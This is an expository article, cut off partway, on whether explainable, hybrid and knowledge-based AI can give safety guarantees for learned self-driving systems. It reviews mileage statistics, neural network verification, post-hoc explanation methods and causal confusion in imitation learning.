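# Explainable, hybrid and knowledge-based AI as routes to safety guarantees for learned driving

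## Learned driving and what it would mean to guarantee it

A self-driving car turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, braking and acceleration. In early systems, engineers programmed most of the driving behaviour by hand. A growing share now comes from neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples or earn a high score. Learned driving is driving behaviour that a network acquires this way, from data or simulated practice.

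Learned driving can cope with traffic too varied to write down as rules, but engineers cannot tell from the network's weights what the car will do in a situation it has not met. Researchers have proposed three remedies. Explainable AI makes the network's decisions understandable to people. Hybrid AI, also called neuro-symbolic AI, combines the network with explicit rules, logic or models. Knowledge-based designs build facts about the world into the system so that it does not have to learn them from driving data. Advocates of each have presented it as a route to safety guarantees, but whether it is one depends on what "guarantee" means. Here, a guarantee is a justified claim that, under stated assumptions, a stated bad outcome cannot happen or happens at most at a stated rate.

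### How a car learns to drive

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. Engineers record what the sensors register and what the driver does while people drive, then train a network to produce the same action from the same input. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the method as needing little computation and good enough for simple driving tasks, but weak in complex ones. One reason is that its errors compound. If the car drifts half a metre from where a human would have been, the camera shows the road from a position that few recordings cover, so the next output is likely to be worse and the drift grows. The recordings also contain few examples of recovery, because good drivers seldom get into trouble.

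A more elaborate form, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the recordings to infer a scoring rule under which the human's driving would have been the best choice, then trains the car to score well on that rule. It needs more computation, but Atakishiyev and colleagues report that it carries over better to rare and unseen situations.

Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. In a simulator, the network picks an action for the car, and the simulator returns the car's next state and a numerical reward. Designers might award points for progress along the route and subtract many points for a collision. Training adjusts the network's weights to favour behaviour with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much weight later rewards receive. Training takes place in simulation because the network has to crash many times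 before it learns to avoid collisions. The penalty discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out, so a trained network can still tend to take risks that gain it progress. The network has also learned only from simulated pedestrians and simulated ice, which may differ from those on real roads.

Developers also have to choose where in the car to use learning. The older design is a chain of modules. Perception finds the objects around the car, localisation works out where the car is, planning chooses what to do, and control turns that choice into steering and pedal commands. Planning is often divided into a further chain. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues, 2019) describes a mission planner that picks the sequence of roads, a behaviour planner that picks manoeuvres such as "slow down" or "turn left", and a local planner that computes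 a smooth path the vehicle can physically follow. Below, "planner" means the part of the system that chooses where the car goes next, and "trajectory" means the path and speeds it proposes for the next few seconds.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain of modules with one network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor input to trajectory or control. Modules pass each other quantities that a person can read, such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, moving left", so an engineer can trace a mistake to its origin, but early mistakes grow as later modules build on them. End-to-end training tunes every internal stage to the driving task, which tends to improve performance but leaves no readable quantities between input and output. Some recent designs keep separate modules and train them jointly with planning as the goal. For guarantees, readable quantities matter more than whether a design is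 called modular or end-to-end, because a rule about keeping clear of cyclists needs the system to represent a cyclist's position explicitly.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The strictest kind is a proof under assumptions. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, a white paper from two German research institutes, use automatic emergency braking as their example. Let S be the set of situations that the designers have identified as safe, and let EB be the effect of the braking manoeuvre on a situation. The property to prove is EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that the manoeuvre leads from any situation in S only to situations in S. If this holds for one step, it holds for every later step, so braking can never take the car out of the safe set. A proof of this type would rule out the stated kind of accident on any road and over any number of miles, as long as its assumptions hold. It would have to assume,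 among other things, that the sensors report positions correctly, that the brakes deliver the deceleration in the model, and that other road users move within the stated limits. Someone also has to specify S, and Rueß and Burton argue that open roads cannot be described completely, since there will always be conditions that nobody foresaw and conditions that change after the design is finished.

A statistical bound requires much less understanding, because testers do not need to know how the network works. They count bad outcomes over many miles and conclude, with a stated confidence, that the true rate lies below some figure. The bound applies to a fleet's overall rate, such as deaths per hundred million miles, and does not establish what a car will do at a particular junction. Testers must also assume that future driving will resemble the test driving and that the system on the road is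 the one they measured.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer breaks that overall claim into smaller ones (the car detects pedestrians at night, it stops safely if a camera fails) and supports each with evidence such as a proof, a test result or a record of how engineers checked the design. A sound case would establish that someone has identified the known hazards and addressed each to a stated standard. That is weaker than a theorem, but a safety case is the only one of these forms that can cover a whole vehicle, and it normally includes proofs and statistics as parts. Its weak point is what Rueß and Burton call semantic gaps, differences between what people intended the system to do and what the specification covers. Because of these gaps, an argument can cover the whole specification and still leave out a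 hazard that leads to an accident.

### Why test driving alone is slow

Driving many miles and counting the accidents seems the obvious way to get a statistical bound. In *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take.

Suppose the true chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very nearly e^(−Fn). After n miles without a fatal failure, one can reject with 95% confidence any F that gave such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest F that remains satisfies e^(−Fn) = 0.05, or Fn = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on F is about 3/n.

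Americans suffered 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives roughly 275 million miles without a single death. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet covers about 22 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years. The same formula gives much friendlier numbers for less severe events, because these are more common:

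| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed (95%) | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | under 4 weeks |

The figure for deaths is a minimum in two ways. It assumes that nobody dies during the test, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting it would also show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the imagined fleet.

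*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, criticizes these estimates because the models from RAND, the supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo all use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a run without failures. It hardly affects the 8.8 billion, because Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only where they expect more than 30 events. Larger fleets are a better answer to the problem of time because they cover the same distance sooner, and commercial operators now run far more than 100 cars. The section on cars on the road covers their record.

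Software updates are a problem even for a large fleet, because the n in 3/n counts only the miles that one particular system drove. If the imagined fleet received a newly trained network every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a fatality would bound its fatality rate at 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. Counting the miles of earlier versions requires showing that the new network is no worse than the old one in any respect that matters, which is hard to do with learned behaviour. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently, a problem that Atakishiyev and colleagues list among the safety issues of machine learning in cars. An update that fixes left turns may also change how the car responds to a child on a scooter. Old miles are still evidence, but how much they count is a judgement that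 has to be defended in the safety case.

### What a proof about a network can cover

If counting is slow, neural network verification can try to prove something about the network directly. A verification problem consists of a network, a bounded set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The task is to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it does not.

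Most tools work by pushing bounds through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes max(0, 2x − y), with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and so does the output. Repeating the calculation for every unit gives a range that is certain to contain the network's final output. If the whole range is acceptable, the proof is done. Often the range is too wide, because the estimates get looser with every layer. The tool then splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether some unit's sum is positive or negative, and bounds each case separately. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so running time can grow exponentially.

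The method works well for small networks with physical inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advice to aircraft on a possible collision course. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. When researchers first checked the standard properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

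Guarantees are harder to prove for cars than for aircraft, mainly because the relevant inputs are harder to specify. For aircraft, a situation such as an intruder ahead at a given distance and closing speed can be written as ranges of five numbers. A camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and no formula picks out the images that contain a pedestrian, which is why a network is needed to find them. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that changing each pixel of one given image by up to a tiny amount cannot alter the network's answer. This proof applies only to images nearly identical to that one. It does not cover an image of a different pedestrian, and it does not establish that the original answer was right.

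One of the competition's tasks shows a partial way round this. The proposers trained a second network to generate camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, with five numbers as its input, and joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every image generated from a small range of those five numbers. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, 8 with a proof and 12 with a counterexample, although the networks in this set have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. But such a proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, and whether these cover what a real camera records is again an empirical question.

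Size is the other obstacle. The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Verification tools attempt proofs about how it responds to changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Driving models built on large language models have billions of parameters. The type of network also matters. Transformers, the architecture behind most large models, are hard to verify, so the competition's ViT benchmark, a set of robustness questions about two transformers that classify images, uses networks shrunk to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Both are about 60% accurate on a simple ten-class image task. Other tasks in the competition include larger networks with transformer parts, but those take only four or five numbers as input. The competition's version of the object detector YOLO takes images of 52 by 52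 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original.

The tools run out of time even well within these limits. On two mid-sized image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool answered 160 of 200 robustness questions. Training a network to make proofs easier helps, but it lowers accuracy. One such network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel value, classified 57% of test images correctly and had a proven correct answer for 35%.

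Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. Their long-term goal is for tools to produce the proof itself. Until they do, a safety guarantee should list the verifier's correctness among its assumptions.

### A guarantee that researchers did obtain

Verification can still contribute to a guarantee if the network is not required to be free of mistakes. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that measures how often the network makes mistakes and builds a conventional controller around it that meets its requirements despite these mistakes.

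Their driving example is a car that drives itself but may ask the human to take over, so the human has to stay reasonably alert. A network uses eye movements, heart rate, data from the car and other information to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, including no alert. Too few alerts leave a distracted driver in charge at a bad moment, and too many are a nuisance.

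The method has three stages. In the first, the researchers run the network on test data not used in training and apply up to two quick checks to each prediction. One checks whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%, the other whether the prediction is locally robust. The researchers then count the errors separately for predictions that pass and predictions that fail. In the paper's other example, a robot must avoid a moving obstacle. When no collision was ahead, the network was right in 95% of the cases that passed the confidence check and 50% of those that failed it.

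Next, a software tool inserts these error rates into a Markov chain, a model that lists the system's states and the probabilities of moving between them. The original chain represents perception as perfect, and the new one includes the network's mistakes. Finally, a search program proposes controllers, and a model checker (a program that computes properties of such chains) calculates each one's expected risk and nuisance. The search keeps controllers that satisfy both limits and offer the best trade-offs between risk and nuisance. On the road, the controller would receive the result of the checks along with each prediction. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*, the controller can then react confidently to trustworthy outputs and conservatively to the rest.

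The resulting guarantee is that, over a 45-minute trip, the expected total risk score is at most 100 and the expected nuisance score at most 6,000. This assumes that the test data, which came from a user study in a driving simulator, are representative of the drivers the system will meet. It also assumes that the Markov chain describes drivers and car correctly, and that the risk score, which the designers defined, tracks real danger. Since the limits apply to averages, a single trip can exceed them. The main limitation is that this network only classifies the driver and never steers. A planner choosing a path through a crowded junction cannot select from three possible answers as this network does, and a Markov chain that modelled all of the planner's surroundings would face the same open world that makes a complete specification impossible.

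The error rates also apply only to one trained network, so they are no longer valid after an update. A follow-up, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), uses new measurements of the updated network to compute a new controller. This is a simpler way to handle updates than test driving, because the measurement needs a test set rather than millions of miles of driving.

### What the safety standards cover

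The car industry organises its safety cases around international standards. One of these, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It grades these hazards from A (lowest) to D (highest) and sets stricter requirements for higher grades.

A learned planner can cause a crash even when every component works as built, because its training did not prepare it for the situation. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of hazard, including foreseeable misuse by people. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, such as how to set safety requirements, manage training data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both documents set out what a manufacturer has to argue, but neither gives a method for producing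 evidence that a particular network will behave safely.

### The gaps that the three remedies are meant to fill

Explainable AI aims to supply the missing reasons for a network's decisions. A network can pass every test for the wrong reason. Fraunhofer IKS's *Playing it safe with machine learning* describes one that tells polar bears from grizzlies by the amount of snow in the picture. An explanation that correctly identifies what caused a decision would expose such errors before they cause harm, and would give a safety case evidence about situations beyond the test set. Some methods compute the explanation after the decision. Others make the planner decide through readable concepts or conditions, which can also be small enough for a verifier to check.

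Nobody can prove that a large driving network will never propose a trajectory that leads to a collision. Hybrid AI therefore adds a separate checker, which can test each proposed trajectory against explicit rules, and a fallback manoeuvre, which can take over when a trajectory fails. The proof then has to cover a short program instead of millions of weights. The safety guarantee still depends on perception, because the checker cannot protect a pedestrian whom the sensors missed.

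Built-in knowledge is meant for situations that are missing from the data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will divide 100% probability between cat and dog when shown an elephant, and a driving network has no better basis for judging a scene unlike anything in its training. Designers can supply some of the missing facts, such as that a car has a minimum turning radius or that a cyclist who passes behind a van continues to exist. If they build such a fact in as a hard constraint, a condition that holds whatever the network's weights are, it also holds in scenes that no one recorded.

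## Explanations computed after the decision

A post-hoc explanation of a network's decision is computed by a separate procedure, usually after the network has produced its output. It requires little or no change to the network, so engineers can apply it to a planner that already drives well. For safety work the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the decision, but an unfaithful explanation can look just as convincing.

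Suppose a car with an end-to-end planner approaches a crossing. The traffic light is red, a van ahead is slowing down, and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The planner receives the front camera image and outputs a trajectory that stops the car. The decision is right, but an engineer wants to know whether the pedestrian influenced it, because the next crossing may have a pedestrian and no van or red light.

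### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the decision is to each pixel of the input image x. The engineer picks one number from the output, such as the planned speed two seconds ahead, and calls it S(x). The explanation is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which gives the rate at which S changes with a small change in each pixel. Displayed as a picture, the gradient is a saliency map, which in this scene might highlight the pedestrian's outline.

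For a linear function S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which describes the function everywhere. A deep network is not linear, so the gradient describes it only for images almost identical to this one. A bright patch on the pedestrian means that tiny changes to those pixels would alter the planned speed. It does not show that the car would have driven on without the pedestrian, since removing a person is a large change. A dark patch does not show that the pedestrian was irrelevant, because if the planned speed is already zero and cannot go lower, the gradient may be close to zero everywhere, even if the car stopped for the pedestrian. A variant called Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, but the result depends on which blank image the engineer chose.

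One of the first explanation methods for learned driving used the network's internal activations instead of gradients. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, studied PilotNet, Nvidia's network for computing a steering angle from a single camera image. They averaged the activations in each layer, enlarged the top layer's map to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings and the lower parts of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge.

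PilotNet's developers tested whether the image regions highlighted in their maps controlled the steering. Across 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways and left the rest in place, then did the reverse. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is much better evidence than the appearance of the maps. Because the result is a median, it supports the claim that PilotNet usually steers by lane markings, road edges and other cars, but not that it always does. Steering was the only output, so the test doesn't explain why a car brakes.

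### Attention maps

Some networks contain an attention layer, which computes a weight for each part of the image and multiplies that part's features by it. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering network with such a layer. It turned each image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells with 64 features per cell and gave the cells weights that added up to 1. The weights form an attention map when drawn over the image. Making the map takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes the weights anyway.

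A cell whose weight is near zero had little chance to influence the steering through this layer. A large weight shows only that the cell's features were passed on, and later layers may have ignored them. Kim and Canny point out that this happens because the network has to attend to bushes where road signs often stand before it can tell that there is no sign. They therefore grouped the attended areas into blobs, blanked out each blob in turn and reran the network. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that they were not a cause of the steering. Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added plain attention to the planner ChauffeurNet and got maps too vague to help interpret the planner.

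### Removing an object

A more direct method is to change the scene and see whether the trajectory changes. An engineer uses an image editor to erase the pedestrian and fill the gap with plausible road, which is called inpainting, and then reruns the planner. If the new trajectory drives on, the pedestrian's presence affected the plan in this scene, provided that the edit changed nothing else important. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which removing a pedestrian changed "stop" to "go".

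If the car still plans to stop with the pedestrian removed, the planner may have ignored the pedestrian, or it may have taken the pedestrian into account but had another sufficient reason to stop, such as the red light or the van. Removing one object at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Testing every combination of n objects would take 2ⁿ edited images.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, ran removal tests on Alpamayo 1, Nvidia's open vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs text and a trajectory. From each of 210 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, they took a frame with many visible objects. A generative image model then removed one object at a time, which gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. Alpamayo produces several random trajectories for each image, so they averaged these and measured the mean distance between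 the average trajectories before and after the removal. They did this three times with different random seeds.

The average effects by object type look sensible. Removing a bus shifted the trajectory by 0.66 metres, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had a larger effect than green ones (0.76 against 0.23 metres), although the colour could be determined for only 119 of 531 lights.

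The results for individual objects are much less reassuring. Only about 40% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed in the top three across seeds, and about 6% of all objects kept their exact rank. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues conclude that the attributions show reliable patterns by class but are unreliable for single objects.

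Some of this instability may come from the set-up. The researchers blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so Alpamayo had far less input than usual. They also report no control in which the editor repaints a patch of empty road, so it is hard to tell how much of a 0.35-metre shift comes from the missing car rather than the repainting or random sampling. They found that 49% of removals brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's and interpreted this as a sign that the model uses the scene as a whole, but random shifts could also produce a figure near 50%.

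Other recent work addresses these problems. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which tests image description rather than driving, repeats its removals with a second, different type of inpainting model, and its main finding holds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares each trajectory shift with the shift caused by blanking the cameras, which provides a reference for judging how large a shift in metres is.

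Panda and colleagues also followed each removal through the inside of the model. Alpamayo has a vision encoder, a language model and a "trajectory expert" that turns the language model's result into a path. They compared internal values with and without the object, in particular at the last position before the trajectory expert takes over. Here the median difference was only 0.0002, on a scale where 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. They then divided the cases at the median of this difference and at the median change in trajectory accuracy:

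| Change at the handoff | Change in trajectory accuracy | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Large | Small | 16.9% |
| Small | Large | 16.9% |

Dividing at the medians makes the shares come in equal pairs, so their exact size means little. The cases in the bottom row matter most for safety, because the trajectory moved by as much as 1.18 metres on average with almost no change at the handoff. A monitor checking only the handoff would have missed this movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a related method that alters objects as well as removing them, such as by turning a green light red, to test which internal features respond.

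### Causal confusion

Engineers have a particular reason to check what a planner reacts to if it learned by imitation, because it may rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this error causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, they illustrate it with a network that learns from recordings showing the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the lamp, so it learns to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp comes on only after the network has braked, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked out.

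The lamp is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the game Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings and played worse. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game, where one network saw the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not:

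| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures vary widely between runs, but the same network did worse on every driving measure. A safety case based on accuracy on recorded data would have favoured that network, even though it crashed about twice as often.

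De Haan and colleagues propose training one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then finding the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Later researchers addressed narrower versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat their previous action, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where humans looked to direct the network to the relevant parts of the image. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that nobody has shown any existing fix to work on another form of the problem, and calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning". There is some dispute about the diagnosis, since earlier work attributed the same failures to the car drifting into situations that the recordings do not cover,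 but the hazard exists under either diagnosis. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) found that learned correlations which need not be causal frequently affect the predictions of end-to-end driving models. The researchers used what they found inside a model to modify it, and the modified version chose safer trajectories.

A post-hoc explanation may not reveal causal confusion to someone who is not looking for it. In the case of the lamp, a faithful map would highlight the dashboard, and any engineer would notice. If the cue is the car's own past motion, the image contains no object to highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks that verifiably relied on planted cues and applied three types of explanation to them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to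 look for, especially one that was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that score input features also sometimes highlighted a planted cue that the network did not use.

### Whether a saliency map depends on the network at all

A saliency map can look right to a human without reflecting what the network learned. Even a program that only traces outlines would highlight a pedestrian. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this problem. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes in either test, it cannot explain what the network learned.

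Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through the network and gives crisp, attractive pictures, but its maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had become random, but the signs of the pixel values changed almost at once. All these tests used image classifiers, so they show how a method can fail but not how often it fails in a driving network.

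Later work weakened the case against particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if an image contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so its map will match the trained network's for a reason unrelated to the method. They built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the test, giving clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test can also be too lenient, since maps made of random noise score very well on it. When they covered parts of the image according to each map's ranking, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did.

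Neither paper disputes that an explanation has to depend on the network. But passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, and failing it may be an artefact of the images, so engineers have to rely on intervention tests like those Kim and Canny used. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also gives a computer-checked proof that when input features are correlated, no method can produce a ranking of them that is faithful, stable and complete at once. Correlated features are normal in traffic, where red lights, slowing vans and crossing pedestrians tend to appear together.

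### Explanations in safety engineering

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 publications from three databases and sorts their methods by their use in safety work. Some systems are interpretable by design, such as the planners with readable concepts in the next section. For networks that aren't interpretable, engineers can fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network's decisions. They can also read by-products such as heat maps and attention weights, which the review calls auxiliary explanations. An interpretable monitor checks the network's output while the car drives. Before release, engineers can use interpretable programs to generate dangerous behaviour by other road users and test the car against it.

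According to the review, surrogates cannot give formal guarantees on safety. This is because a proof about the decision tree applies to the network only where the two agree, and they are most likely to disagree in unusual situations. Most methods for end-to-end systems belong to the auxiliary group. Kuznietsov and colleagues write that methods in this group usually reveal too little about the decision process to improve safety.

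Kuznietsov and colleagues' own proposal, SafeX, combines several of these uses. A monitoring system sits between the car and its users, checks the output of perception, planning and control, and answers passengers' questions. In one version, a decision tree verifies the planner's decisions and heat maps accompany the camera network. Interpretable functions can take over if a monitor reports behaviour that it cannot verify. SafeX is a concept that the review does not test on a vehicle or in simulation. Kuznietsov and colleagues compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The layers can cover for each other only when they fail on different occasions, and a decision tree that gets its list of objects from the same perception module as the planner will miss any pedestrian that the module misses.

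In one of two small studies of what explanations can add to safety, Atakishiyev and colleagues showed six clips of 4 to 12 seconds to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three real drives but failed on three simulated ones. Asked why the car was turning left when it was turning right, it answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. It also answered as if there were a red light when a question wrongly suggested one, and when a car drove through a red light, it answered that the light had turned green. Six hand-picked clips can't establish an error rate. A more basic limitation is that Video-LLaVA was not driving, so even its correct answers were only plausible descriptions of the scene and did not show what caused the car's behaviour.

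The other study reinterprets results by Cui and colleagues on a network that learned to follow a car by reinforcement learning. The network had five inputs: the distance to the car in front and the forward and sideways speeds of both cars. Cui and colleagues applied SHAP, which estimates how much revealing an input changes the output, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Distance and the two forward speeds dominated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that engineers could therefore simplify the system by dropping the sideways speeds. That would be a safety risk, because SHAP scores averaged over ordinary car-following will be low for an input that matters only rarely, and the sideways speed of the car in front matters when it swerves.

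### From one explained decision to a guarantee

Let f be the planner and X a class of situations, for instance all crossings with a pedestrian within 30 metres. A strict guarantee is a claim that, for every x in X, the trajectory f(x) does not hit the pedestrian. A post-hoc explanation concerns one situation x₀. The gradient describes f only very close to x₀, and a removal test compares f only on the original image and the edited one, so neither constrains what f does elsewhere in X.

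*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers a family of scoring methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It shows that for any score such a method might give a feature, there are models that get this score but behave in opposite ways near the input. For example, one planner might slow down as a pedestrian comes closer and another might speed up, although distance gets the same score in both. Someone who saw only the scores could do no better than guess which planner was which. The theorem holds for sufficiently flexible classes of models, and it does not mean that every real pair of planners is this hard to tell apart.

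Repeating the test over many scenes supports a statistical claim. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 independent scenes in which only the pedestrian calls for braking, and the planner no longer brakes in any of them once the pedestrian is removed. By the 3/n rule for runs without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the test would fail in at most about one such scene in 1,000. This assumes that the scenes represent the roads where the car will drive and that the edits change nothing else. Even then, the claim covers only what the planner reacts to, and a planner that always brakes because of the pedestrian can still brake too late.

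Explanations are more useful for refuting safety claims than for establishing them. One convincing case in which the planner brakes for the van and ignores the pedestrian refutes the claim that it always responds to pedestrians, and engineers can use that case to decide what data to collect. In a safety case, post-hoc methods can therefore help find hazards and support narrow claims about what influences the planner, but the claim that the car avoids collisions needs other evidence.

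### Passengers and investigators

Post-hoc methods are better suited to accident investigation, which concerns a single case. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl and nobody sees it. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94% expected it to stop. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that cars keep a log of actions and explanations for investigators. Their own experiment shows that such a log could mislead, because Video-LLaVA would have recorded a green light for the car that ran a red one. Raw sensor data and a copy of the planner would serve an investigator better, because they allow removal tests on the actual scene.

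An explanation can warn passengers that the car has made a mistake. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85 and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have let a passenger step in. The message would work because it gives the speed limit the car actually used, which a passenger can check by looking out of the window.

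Passengers usually cannot check the cause of a decision in this way. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a study in which written explanations increased the trust of users and manufacturers, although the explanations did not necessarily match the decisions. They warn that attention maps can likewise be plausible without being faithful, and lead people to rely on the car too much. A passenger who reads "slowing for pedestrian" while a pedestrian is in view cannot tell that the planner was reacting to the van. The passenger may then stop watching at the next crossing, where there is no van to make the car slow down.

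## Planners that decide through readable concepts

Engineers can build a planner that makes every decision using only quantities a person can read. Displaying those quantities gives a faithful explanation of the decision, because no separate procedure has to infer the cause afterwards. The explanation can still describe the road incorrectly, and a quantity can contain more information than its name suggests.

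The smallest change to a learned planner is to add a concept layer, in which each unit stands for a named human concept such as "close to cyclist". Other planners choose a path using a map of penalties that engineers can lay over a plan of the street. The strictest approach replaces the network with a decision tree or a short program, which a verifier can check in full.

### How CW-Net works

Most research on explainable driving has stayed in simulation, as Tomov (2026) notes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post by the robotaxi company Motional. An exception is the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which Motional and MIT ran in a test car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a preprint of the paper Nature published in 2026.

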